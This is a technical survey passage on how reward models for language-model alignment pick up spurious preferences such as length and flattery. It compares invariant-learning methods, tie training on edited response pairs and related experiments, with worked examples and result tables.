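The model of environments in the first section describes a different situation, in which the bias b_e itself varies. It varies between pools A and B, whose total weights on length are 1.2 and 0.4. It would also vary between two prompt domains if the same people rewarded length more in factual answers than in stories.

Suppose that one response is more accurate by one unit and is longer by one unit in half of the pairs and shorter by one unit in the other half. The more accurate response wins with probability

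- ½[σ(2.7) + σ(0.3)] = 75.6% in pool A, and
- ½[σ(1.9) + σ(1.1)] = 81.0% in pool B.

Length is now unrelated to accuracy, but accuracy alone still does not give an invariant predictor. The stronger bias in pool A overrides accuracy more often, so choices there look noisier. Adding length to the predictor does not help, because the right weight for it differs between the two pools. In this example, the only score that meets the exact condition is a constant, which predicts even odds for every pair.

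The practical penalty behaves differently because it depends only on a weighted average of the errors. It is zero both for the constant score and for a score with weights of about 1.46 on accuracy and 0.65 on length, which fits the choices much better. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both pools would give weights of about 1.46 and 0.78. IRM would therefore lower the weight on length only from 0.78 to 0.65, however strong the penalty. Neither weight on length is related to the intended weight w, which could be 0 or 1.2 without changing any of the choices.

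Prompt domains are harder to use than annotator pools because the prompt usually reveals the domain, whereas a reward model has no information about who will judge a response. A flexible model can learn a weight of 1.2 on length for factual questions and 0.4 for stories. It then predicts every choice probability correctly, so the penalty is zero in both domains and the loss is as low as it can be. With enough data, IRM selects the same reward model as ordinary training, including both biases. The comparison is useful only if the designer forces the model to give length the same weight in all domains. Even then, as with annotator pools, the data would show only how the biases differ.

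### How many domains, and how different

Even if people choose by a fixed rule, two or three domains are rarely enough to identify it. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model with a label y of +1 or −1 and two groups of features. The invariant features have the average y·μ_c in every environment. The other d_e features have the average y·μ_e, which varies with the environment e. The learner sees an unknown mixture of all the features and has unlimited data. If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the invariant predictor when there are more than d_e environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d_e or fewer environments, if the averages μ_e are linearly independent, some predictor that relies on the varying features also meets the IRM condition and has a lower loss than the invariant predictor, so IRM selects it.

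This can happen with two features and two domains. Suppose length and the number of headings each have a variance of 1. Their averages are 1.0y and 0.5y in the first domain, and 0.5y and 1.0y in the second. Each feature predicts the label better in one domain than in the other. Their sum has an average of 1.5y and a variance of 2 in both domains, so it predicts the label equally well in both, and IRM keeps it. Adding a third domain could lead IRM to reject the sum, but with twenty style features a developer would need at least 21 domains.

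Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the problem can be worse when the mixture is nonlinear, which is the realistic case for text. They construct a predictor that has almost no penalty and matches the invariant one on all but an exponentially small share of the training data. But in a new environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary model on nearly every input. If the spurious correlations also reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time.

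Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, state a condition on how the environments must differ. In their model, d features include k invariant dimensions, and the vector μ_e lists how strongly each of the other d − k dimensions goes with the label in environment e. The matrix

F = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments,

must have rank d − k, which means that the differences between environments cover every spurious direction. Apart from degenerate cases, this is enough to identify the invariant part. The rank of F is at most the number of environments minus one, so the condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments, the same count as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' result. Fewer can suffice if the spurious variation has a simple structure. On the other hand, 21 domains that differ only in how length goes with people's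 choices leave the other nineteen features of style untouched. If μ_e is the same everywhere, no amount of data identifies the invariant part.

Invariant features are also easier to identify when the environments differ more. In a version of the model where every spurious direction varies enough, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how far apart the environments are, so doubling γ quarters that number. When Zhou and colleagues raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6 in simulations, the share of invariant features that their method selected correctly rose from 20% to 100%.

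They also compared IRM with ordinary training on handwritten digits whose colour is a spurious clue to the label. When the environments went from identical to very different, accuracy on the worst group rose from 54% to 76% for ordinary training and from 61% to 84% for IRM. Changing the environments therefore improved accuracy far more than changing the method. IRM was also 7 points ahead when the environments were identical, so part of its advantage must come from something other than differences between environments.

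Even when the answer is identifiable, a practical algorithm may not find it. Zhou and colleagues construct cases that an exhaustive search could solve with a moderate amount of data. If a related problem in sparse recovery is as hard as they assume, no efficient algorithm can solve these cases with a similar amount of data.

### Environments that nobody has labelled

Preference datasets often mix many sources without recording them, so it is tempting to let an algorithm find the environments. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible in general without further information. Their counterexample has a binary label and two binary features. In the pooled data, the first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85% of the time. Two different processes produce exactly these data:

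- The first feature matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while the second matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- The second feature matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while the first matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

The first feature is invariant in one process, and the second is invariant in the other. Without environment labels, we cannot tell from the data which process generated it. Lin and colleagues prove that similar alternatives exist whenever the spurious features are related to the label.

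They tested this on two datasets of coloured digits, with shape as the invariant feature in the first and colour in the second. EIIL, a method that infers environments using an ordinary model's mistakes, reached 67% accuracy on new data when shape was invariant and 18% when colour was. IRM with the true environment labels reached 66% and 85%, respectively. EIIL had a built-in bias towards treating shape as invariant, which was correct only in the first dataset.

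Lin and colleagues propose dividing the data using side information recorded with each example, such as its date or location. They give two conditions for this to work and prove that their method needs both. First, once the invariant features are known, the side information must not help predict the label any further. Second, for every spurious feature, some division of the data based on the side information must change how that feature relates to the label. Groups built from the inputs and labels can violate the first condition. For instance, if a developer groups comparisons by whether the longer response won, group membership reveals which response was chosen.

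The first condition also rules out the annotator pool's identity when the pools have different biases. In the example above, the more accurate response wins 75.6% of the time in pool A and 81.0% in pool B, so knowing the pool helps predict the choice even when accuracy is known. A prompt's topic qualifies only if people choose by the same rule on every topic. One test used photographs of faces, where gender was a spurious clue to whether a person was smiling. Worst-case accuracy was 48% with ordinary training, 48% with one recorded attribute as side information, and 67% with seven. IRM reached 75% when it had the true groups.

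*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) infers groups later, during policy training. A classifier splits the policy's responses into two groups so that their average rewards differ as much as possible. The policy then learns to get a high reward overall while keeping the difference between the groups small. The method also loosens the penalty for drifting from the reference model on examples where the policy does badly.

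Human judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained by a standard method on 28.5% of helpfulness prompts, preferred the standard one on 10.8%, and rated the rest as ties. The grouping contributed to the improvement, since without it the policy's win rate on prompts about harmful topics, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 40.4% to 31.1%.

However, the reward model stays fixed, so the method cannot correct its biases. If the reward model gives too much reward for length, the policy can close the reward gap between groups by writing longer answers in the lower-scoring group. The groups separate prompts by how hard they are for the policy, and rewards can be equal across groups no matter how biased the annotators are.

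### When the ideal response depends on the task

All these methods assume that a feature has the same value in every domain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a simple case in which it does not. Let z be the conciseness of a response, and let the reward be

- β₀(z − γ₀)² for summaries, and
- β₁(z − γ₁)² for creative writing,

with γ₀ > γ₁, because the best summary is more concise than the best story. For γ₀ and γ₁ to be the best levels, β₀ and β₁ must be negative.

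If both are −10 and the ideal level of conciseness is 0.8 for summaries and 0.4 for stories, raising conciseness from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 1.6 to a summary's reward and subtracts 1.6 from a story's. Unbiased annotators would choose the more concise response in 83% of such summary pairs and 17% of such story pairs. They would make the same choices if conciseness had no value and they had opposite biases in the two domains. A designer who forces the weight on conciseness to be equal in both domains would treat the whole effect as bias, and the reward model would learn to give conciseness no weight.

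The obvious fix is to let the reward depend on the task as well as the response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this is usually necessary, because a feature of the prompt cancels out of a comparison only if it adds the same amount to both rewards. But a model that can value conciseness differently in each domain can also learn a different bias in each domain. The designer therefore has to decide which differences between tasks are legitimate, for instance by letting the ideal length vary while holding the value of accuracy constant.

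### Overlap and who writes the prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also set out when a reward model can predict choices about text it has never seen. Two of their requirements, described in the first section, are overlap and the absence of hidden traits that influence both the text and the choice. Overlap cannot hold for whole texts, because a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of all possible responses. They therefore assume that a limited set of features determines the reward, and require overlap only among combinations of these features. The recorded choice must also be the one the annotator would make when shown that pair. Under these assumptions, the probability of a choice on a new pair equals the rate of that choice among observed pairs with the same features.

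Their first experiment shows the harm caused by weak overlap. They defined the true reward as one quarter of UltraFeedback's truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score. They then varied the correlation between the two scores across training sets and tested the models on new data where the correlation was negative.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy with negative correlation |
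|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test set would hardly reveal the problem, because accuracy on similar data falls by less than 2 points. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, close to the value in the third row. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical difficulty, since every combination of the two qualities still occurs and unlimited data would separate them. Domains with different correlations would help by supplying more examples of the rare combinations.

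A second problem is that when annotators write their own prompts, the mix of annotators changes with the domain. Unless the developer assigns prompts at random, a difference between domains in how much response length matters could come from the topic or from the annotators.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme version with the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments in HH-RLHF. Using an augmented dataset with synthetic labels, they could score every pair by either objective. They varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt and compared three reward models that received the objective along with the text:

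- The base model takes the objective as one more input.
- The multihead model computes one representation of the text and has a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to predict the objective from the representation, while the representation learns to prevent this.

When the objective always matched the prompt type in training, all three models had just below 55% accuracy on pairs where the two did not match. Accuracy on these mismatched pairs rose as more of them appeared in training. The multihead model did better than the base model, and the adversarial model did best, especially when mismatched pairs were rare.

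The adversarial training discourages the representation from encoding the prompt type, which is right if the type should not matter once the objective is known. In the example of summaries and stories, however, the model needs the type to judge conciseness, and the training would tend to remove that information. This test does not cover that risk. The experiment also gave the models each annotator's objective, which real datasets rarely record.

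Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several environments might allow identification under weaker assumptions. They leave the use of several datasets to future work.

### What reward models learn from particular datasets

Preference datasets differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so developers might treat each one as an environment. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for cues that reflect the dataset rather than human preference, using the PRISM conversations and an English subset of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets, so that every comparison was in the training data of 20 copies and missing from the other five. They measured how strongly a comparison was memorised by how much more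 probability the 20 copies trained on it gave to the annotator's choice than the other five did.

Apart from the strength of the annotator's preference, the clearest influences on memorisation came from how the datasets were built. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, the reward models favoured the style of certain language models and did badly on unseen pairs in which a response from one of those models lost. In Community Alignment, they did badly on unseen comparisons by people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated participants. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as an artefact of data collection, but education and recruitment wave overlap so heavily that a real difference in preferences could produce the same result.

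Comparing environments could expose a preference for a particular language model's writing style, since a model that writes the better answers in one domain may write the worse ones in another. A preference for length is harder to expose. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models gave high scores to longer and more compliant responses on unseen pairs. When the better response was short or a refusal, the reward models tended to choose it only after training on that pair. These findings are associations, and the estimates for unseen pairs rest on only five copies each. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

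Reward models also lose accuracy when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another that supposedly measures the same quality. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of three helpfulness datasets and tested each model on all three.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
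| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scored almost 12 points lower than the one trained on the target data. The average gap across all tests, which included harmlessness datasets and a second family of models, was 5.2 points. All the models learned from the datasets' original labels, so poor supervision did not cause the gap.

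Weak overlap between training and test comparisons may explain part of this. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports a similar test in which reward models were trained on four datasets and then judged UltraFeedback pairs. How well the training comparisons connected to the test comparisons helped explain accuracy, even after accounting for the size of the score gaps.

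The drop in accuracy does not show which assumption failed because, as Le and colleagues stress, prompts, response styles and labelling rules all change together. HelpSteer3 collects graded preferences from several people, while UltraFeedback derives its labels from GPT-4's ratings. The average preferred response has 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The drop could come from a new mix of features, a different bias, or a real difference in what counts as helpful.

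Their statistics on length also show that comparing some environments reveals little about whether a feature is spurious. The preferred response is the longer one in 56% of pairs in HelpSteer3, 56% in UltraFeedback and 59% in Anthropic Helpful. These rates are so similar that comparing the three datasets would give a developer little reason to call length spurious. In the three harmlessness datasets, the rate is between 34% and 43%. Adding those would make the link between length and preference look unstable, but many of the shorter preferred responses there may be refusals that were rightly preferred.

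## Edited pairs that hold quality fixed

A developer can vary annotator pools and prompt domains only as much as the available data allow, but can create more variation by editing a response so that only a chosen feature changes. A tie is an edited pair that the developer labels as equally good. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) say that this approach assumes people's preferences stay the same when the spurious features change and the others are held fixed.

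### What a perfect edited pair measures

In the earlier example, effort makes answers both longer and more accurate. The intended reward a depends only on accuracy, yet it fails the independence test, while the distorted score a − 0.5s passes. If the rewriting works perfectly, an edited pair distinguishes the two correctly. Padding an answer changes s but not a, so the intended reward is the same for both versions, while the distorted score is lower for the longer one. Edited pairs therefore test counterfactual invariance directly, and the developer doesn't have to measure accuracy because it cancels when one version's score is subtracted from the other's.

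People's choices on such a pair still mix value and bias. If two responses differ only by one unit of length, pool A picks the longer one 77% of the time and pool B picks it 60% of the time. From these rates we can again work out only each pool's total weight on length, which is 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

A tie label does divide the total between value and bias, because it replaces the annotators' judgment. The developer marks the two responses as equal whatever pool A would have picked, which amounts to declaring that w = 0 for the feature the edit changes. This imposed label supplies the information that identifies the reward.

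### How a tie acts on the weights

Take a linear reward model with weights θ_c on the features that matter and θ_s on the spurious ones. In a tie, the first group is the same in both responses and the second differs by d, so the score gap is m = θ_s · d. Developers usually assign the winner at random, which on average gives the loss

ℓ = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

Its derivative with respect to m is ½[σ(m) − σ(−m)], which equals σ(m) − ½, or ½ tanh(m/2). Since m depends only on θ_s, the gradient is

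- zero for θ_c, and
- ½ tanh(m/2) · d for θ_s.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) derives this result for direct preference optimization, where m and the gradient each gain a factor of β. The push is proportional to how far the predicted choice probability is from one half. It is 0.27 per unit of length for a model that has learned pool A's weight of 1.2, 0.10 when the weight falls to 0.4, and zero when the weight is zero.

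Ordinary comparisons keep the fitted length weight above zero even when ties are added. Suppose that, among pairs that differ only by a unit of length, half carry pool A's judgments and half are ties, labeled at random. The longer response then wins 63% of the time, and the fitted weight is 0.55. With nine ties for every real judgment, the weight is 0.11. These results are the same whether w is 0 or 1.2, so if people do value length, the ties reduce the weight on that value along with the bias.

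A tie also constrains the reward model only along the direction of its edit. If every edit that adds a unit of length also adds a heading, the ties require only that the two weights sum to zero, so a model could still give length a weight of 0.5 and headings a weight of -0.5. Ties on edits that change only length would rule this out. They would not constrain the weight on flattery, however, so a developer who wants to cover twenty style features needs edits in twenty independent directions.

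### Where the annotators' liking for length goes

In the earlier tie-training paper, Moya and colleagues work out why ordinary training puts weight on spurious features. Let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's, μ the average of Δφ, and Σ the average of ΔφΔφᵀ. When score gaps are small, the best weights for a reward model approximately satisfy

Σθ = 2μ.

Spurious weights can come from a mean difference, where winning responses have more of a spurious feature on average, or from leakage, where the feature correlates with quality and takes some of the weight that should go to quality. The paper proves that if either is present, the spurious weights are generically nonzero, however large the sample.

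If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula and ignore length, the two contributions cancel exactly and the equation gives a length weight of zero, even when accurate responses are usually long. For pool A, it gives 1.2. Correlation between length and quality is therefore harmless in a correctly specified linear model with unlimited data, but it does harm when the model measures quality poorly or when annotators' choices depart from the formula.

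Once ties have forced the length weight to zero, correlation also affects the other weights. Pool A's comparisons still reflect its liking for length, and training shifts part of that liking onto features correlated with length. If differences in accuracy and length have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the same approximation gives accuracy a weight of 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.1. If accuracy is the only other feature, this changes the scale of the scores but not their order. But if the reward also includes tact, which is uncorrelated with both, accuracy counts for 40% too much relative to tact. BA-DPO avoids this distortion because it has a separate bias term to absorb the annotators' liking for length, which the ties don't provide.

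Moya and colleagues tested ties on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees correlated with quality in training but did not affect it. For the ties, they chose pairs of hotels that were nearly equal in quality but differed greatly in these five attributes, and labelled the pairs at random.

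| Test data | Ordinary training | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlations suppressed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

In a smaller neural network on artificial data, adding ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to 70%, while adding more ordinary data made no difference.

The ties were correct because the experimenters had decided that renovation year was worthless. Real travellers may prefer a recently renovated hotel, and the same training would teach a model to ignore that. The developer also needs some way to recognise equal quality. A discussion under the forum post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* considers a developer who can't observe quality but has a careful rating of it that is right most of the time. Ties on that rating reduce the model's reliance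 on cruder signs of quality but can't correct the rating's errors. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a way to find ties automatically by looking for answers that agree on the facts and differ in style, but it also relies on an automatic score, in this case of factual agreement, to identify equal answers.

### Choosing which ties to use

A tie on which the model already gives equal scores has no effect, so some ties are worth more than others. *Selective Tie Learning* measures a model's reliance on spurious features by the average squared contribution they make to the score gap:

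E = θ_sᵀ Σ_ss θ_s,

where Σ_ss is the part of Σ that concerns the spurious features. If length is the only one, E is the squared weight on length times the average squared difference in length.

Adding tie j to N ordinary comparisons lowers E by approximately

A_j = (β/2N) · tanh(m_j/2) · ⟨∇E, K⁻¹d_j⟩.

The tanh term is the strength of the push. The last term measures whether the push is in a direction that reduces E. It can be negative, since a tie that changes several features may push some of their weights the wrong way. K describes how strongly the ordinary comparisons resist a change in the spurious weights once the other weights have adjusted. To first order, the effects of different ties add up, so the best k ties are those with the largest A_j.

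Computing A_j takes a lot of computation and requires knowing the spurious features. Picking the ties with the largest absolute score gap |m_j| takes less. If the edits follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as the training data, the expected reduction in E is proportional to m_j tanh(m_j/2), which grows with |m_j|. No other rule that uses only the score gaps does better on average.

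In a log-linear simulation, the predicted effects of single ties had the right sign 99.8% of the time, and 100 ties chosen by score gap raised accuracy as much as about 300 random ones. The experimenters then trained a billion-parameter language model and tested it with the spurious correlations reversed. With 500 ties, accuracy on a hotel task was 92.1% when the ties were chosen by score gap and 74.6% when they were chosen at random. On a task where the model had to prefer safe responses regardless of how many emojis they contained, accuracy was 68.4% and 59.3%, respectively.

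The experimenters controlled the edits in these tasks. With less reliable edits, a large score gap could also mean that the rewriting had damaged the response and the reward model had correctly scored it lower. Selecting pairs with large score gaps would favour those damaged pairs, and labelling them as ties would train the model not to penalise real defects.

### Separating content from style

Edited copies can also shape a model's internal representation, without any preference labels. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, assume that hidden variables z = (c, s) generate each observation. The content c stays the same in the original and the edited copy, while the style s may change. They prove that pairs of originals and copies identify the content up to an invertible function, so that a learned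 representation can contain all of c and nothing of s. The main conditions are as follows:

- The hidden variables are continuous, and a smooth, invertible function turns them into the observation.
- Every edit leaves c exactly as it was.
- Each edit changes a random subset of the style variables, and every style variable has some chance of changing.
- Content may influence style, but style does not influence content.

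One version of the theorem covers an encoder with as many outputs as there are content variables. The encoder is trained to give each original and its edited copy the same output, while spreading the outputs for different observations as widely as possible. Matching the outputs within each pair removes everything that the edits change. Spreading them across observations prevents the encoder from discarding content, since it could otherwise match every pair by always giving the same output.

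The theorem allows content and style to be correlated, unlike the stand-in theorem of Ng and colleagues. If accurate answers tend to be long, accuracy still counts as content as long as the edits change length but not accuracy. The edits therefore define content, so c includes any style feature they never change, and s includes any valuable feature they do change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that people design such edits to preserve meaning, and that this is arguably a weak form of supervision.

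Even a perfect representation of content is not enough to identify the intended reward. If a developer trains a reward model on c with pool A's choices, the model does not receive length as an input but can still attribute some of the annotators' preference for length to accuracy, as in the calculation above. It is also uncertain whether the paper's results for images extend to text, because words are discrete and a rewriting model does not redraw style variables from a known distribution.

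### Edits that change quality

A developer can also edit the features that matter and label the better version as the winner. Such pairs teach the model which features to reward, but they are risky if they cover too few features. Researchers first studied this problem in language classification, where people edited an example just enough to change its correct label. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding such examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less robust.

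Joshi and He (2021) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their linear model, an edit that moves every useful feature to the opposite class leaves the spurious features unchanged. The spurious features then no longer predict the label across the original and edited examples, so training recovers the correct predictor. But a useful feature that the edit misses also stops predicting the label, so the model discards it too. They prove that training on such incomplete edits can be worse than training without edits. In a version of their example where the edited features carry 30% of the useful signal, the squared error is about 0.27 with the edits and 0.17 without them.

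They found the same pattern in a task where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on 1,400 examples, which were either all unedited or made up of originals paired with edits of a single type.

| Training data | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
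| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Models improved on the type of edit they had trained on and usually got worse on the others. With the same amount of data, more varied edits raised accuracy on a different dataset. A reward model developer who edits only for factual accuracy may therefore teach the model to neglect tact. Quality edits that cover too few features can remove values the model would otherwise have learned, whereas ties with the same limitation leave biases in place.

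### Ties made by changing the question

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an influential early method for reward models, does not rewrite responses. It separates two influences on a choice: a contextual signal, which depends on how well a response fits its prompt, and artefacts, which depend only on the responses. For example, if 80% of winning responses are longer than the losing ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words.

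Their remedy combines each comparison with responses taken from two other prompts. The six responses form fifteen pairs, which receive labels by rule:

- In the original pair, the annotator's choice stands.
- In eight pairs, only one response belongs to the prompt, and it wins.
- In six pairs, neither response belongs to the prompt, and the result is a tie.

This raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with the new reward model won 52.5% of length-controlled comparisons, up from 33.5%, on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge.

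Unlike edited pairs, off-topic ties assume that any quality that does not depend on the prompt is an artefact, but people may value clear prose or honesty whatever the question. A tie under an irrelevant prompt x′ also requires only that r(x′,y₁) = r(x′,y₂), and does not restrict r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) under the real prompt x. In a linear model with one weight on length for all prompts, the tie lowers that weight everywhere. A flexible model can learn to ignore length in off-topic answers and still reward it in relevant ones. Liu and colleagues state that training on the enlarged dataset removes the causal arrow from artefact to label. That holds for the labels they constructed, but the dataset still contains the annotators' original choices, with whatever bias those have.

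Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine off-topic ties with quality edits in a method called CROME, which they first released in 2025. It works in five steps:

1. A language model, called the oracle, lists the qualities that matter for each prompt, such as accuracy or conciseness.
2. The oracle rewrites responses to make them better or worse in one quality at a time, and the better version wins.
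3. The developer pairs original and rewritten responses with an irrelevant question and labels them as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model judges the new pairs, and only those it gets wrong or is unsure about remain.
5. The final model trains on the preference loss plus the tie loss ℓ given above, with equal weight.

The irrelevant questions also help offset flaws in the rewriting. If making an answer more accurate also makes it longer, the same two answers appear again under a question that neither helps answer, and there they are labeled a tie.

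The reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle. The table gives the accuracy of models that take both responses as input and predict the winner. reWordBench consists of RewardBench items that have been paraphrased, reformatted or otherwise altered in ways that should not affect the verdict.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
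| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| RewardBench items where the correct response is at least 20 tokens shorter | 65.3% | 68.6% | 83.1% |

A model that preferred short answers would also do well on the last row, but CROME's accuracy is higher on the whole benchmark than on these items, which counts against that explanation. The gains were smaller for models that score each response separately. Among these models, CROME averaged 85.5% on RewardBench and RRM averaged 83.5%, but RRM did better on the hardest chat items.

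Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that CROME needs no list of spurious features, but it does need a list of valuable ones, which the oracle writes. Performance fell considerably when they substituted a fixed list of style features, such as emojis and length. With a weaker oracle, CROME averaged 85.2% on RewardBench. The final models were more accurate than either oracle on this benchmark, so they did more than copy its verdicts, but the oracle still determined what counted as quality. If the oracle treats thoroughness as valuable for every prompt, the reward model learns to do the same.

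Ties under irrelevant questions also worked better than ties between paraphrases or between answers rewritten to match in quality. Those alternatives are closer to true edited pairs and in theory constrain the score where it matters. The result may reflect the quality of the rewriting, since an irrelevant question makes two answers equally useless without any editing.

### Matching responses for length

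Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use edited responses to find comparisons decided by length. They sort responses into five length bins and generate two kinds of rewrite. One changes the length but keeps the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. The other keeps the length but makes the content worse, for example by removing details. A classifier checks whether the meaning is preserved.

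To diagnose a comparison, Kim and colleagues change the length of each response several times and count how often the reward model's preference reverses. If more than half of the rewrites reverse it, they treat the original preference as length bias. Suppose a model trained on pool A compares response A with response B, which is two units shorter and one unit more accurate. Response A gains 2.4 from its extra length and B gains 1.5 from its accuracy, so the model prefers A by 0.9. Once response A is cut to B's length, the model prefers B by 1.5, which reverses the original preference. Kim and colleagues then add the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B as the winner.

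That new label is correct whether w is 0 or 1.2, because B is the more accurate of two equally long responses. The diagnosis is less certain, because if w is 1.2, the original A really was better, and the flip shows only that length affected the verdict. The method assumes that length should not matter and that the reward model's preference between equally long responses reflects their content.

The paper reports less length bias and more concise policies. In a linear model, however, only labels on pairs that differ in length can directly determine the length weight, because the length feature cancels out when the responses are equally long. Equal-length pairs train the model on content and reduce the share of the data in which length plays a role.

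### How people judge edited pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found few ties when people judged edited pairs, which suggests that they did not see the two versions as equal in quality. The pairs differed in length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature and three judgments per pair. Both versions had gone through a rewriting model, so that annotators could not tell them apart by traces of rewriting. Annotators could choose "Tie", but only 2 to 15 of every 100 pairs ended in a tie or a fully split vote.

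Most people preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of the remaining pairs, while four reward models preferred it in 60.1% on average. For jargon, the rates were 20.9% and 47.5%. For lists, the models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often. Across all five features, the reward models and language-model judges in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

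The result for length differs sharply from the result in natural comparisons. In MultiPref, annotators preferred the longer response 73% of the time when the lengths differed substantially. The two studies used different annotators and responses, and annotators may have been more careful in the edited-pair study because they had to justify each choice. But a likely reason is that longer natural responses often contain more content, whereas the edits added words and little else. If so, annotators who seem to like length may really like detail and dislike padding.

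A developer now has two possible targets for the same pair. A tie label sets the target at a 50% preference for each version, while Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a model's rate should be close to the human one. Matching the human rate would penalize padding and strongly favor lists, whereas a tie label would do neither. It would also follow what people choose, but bring their biases back in. People picked the flattering version about half the time, more often than the reward models did, so matching them would mean training the models to pick flattery more often.

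For training, they take comparisons in which neither response shows the feature, have GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and still label the original winner as preferred. This method doesn't use either target directly. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs were enough to fine-tune a model for each feature. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

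| Feature | Model's preference for the edited version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness, and average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for structure and flattery to overcorrection, although both increases are within sampling error.

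In the linear model, overcorrection is a risk because the feature always appears in the losing response. Each pair therefore pushes the feature's weight down, even after it has passed zero, whereas a pair labeled a tie pushes the weight only toward zero. Whether the lower preference for flattery is an overcorrection depends on the target. It moves the models further from people's choices, but a designer who regards flattery as pure bias would count it as progress.

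## When an edit changes more than the style

A tie label is correct only if the edit left the quality of the response unchanged. Moya and colleagues start from existing ties and do not explain how to construct reliable ones. Developers usually have a language model write the edited copies, and these can be better or worse than the originals.

### Why the two versions may differ in quality

The rewriting model may change more than it was asked to. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the original answer is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day, mentions cortisol, and refers to stronger muscles as "muscular fortification". Someone who prefers one version may be reacting to the extra advice or the jargon rather than to the length.

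A better rewriting model could avoid this, unless the edited feature contributes to the response's quality. Suppose a user asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache, and the answer gives the dose and warns people on blood thinners to ask a doctor first. If the answer contains no padding, any shorter version has to leave out useful information, and leaving out the warning would make the answer worse.

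The value of a feature can also depend on the rest of the response. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) argue that adding "I'm not entirely sure, but" before an answer should not raise a capable reward model's score for a correct answer or lower its score for a wrong one. All five reward models they tested preferred wrong answers without the phrase. Labelling the versions with and without the phrase as ties would remove that preference, but it would also teach the model that expressing doubt is never useful.

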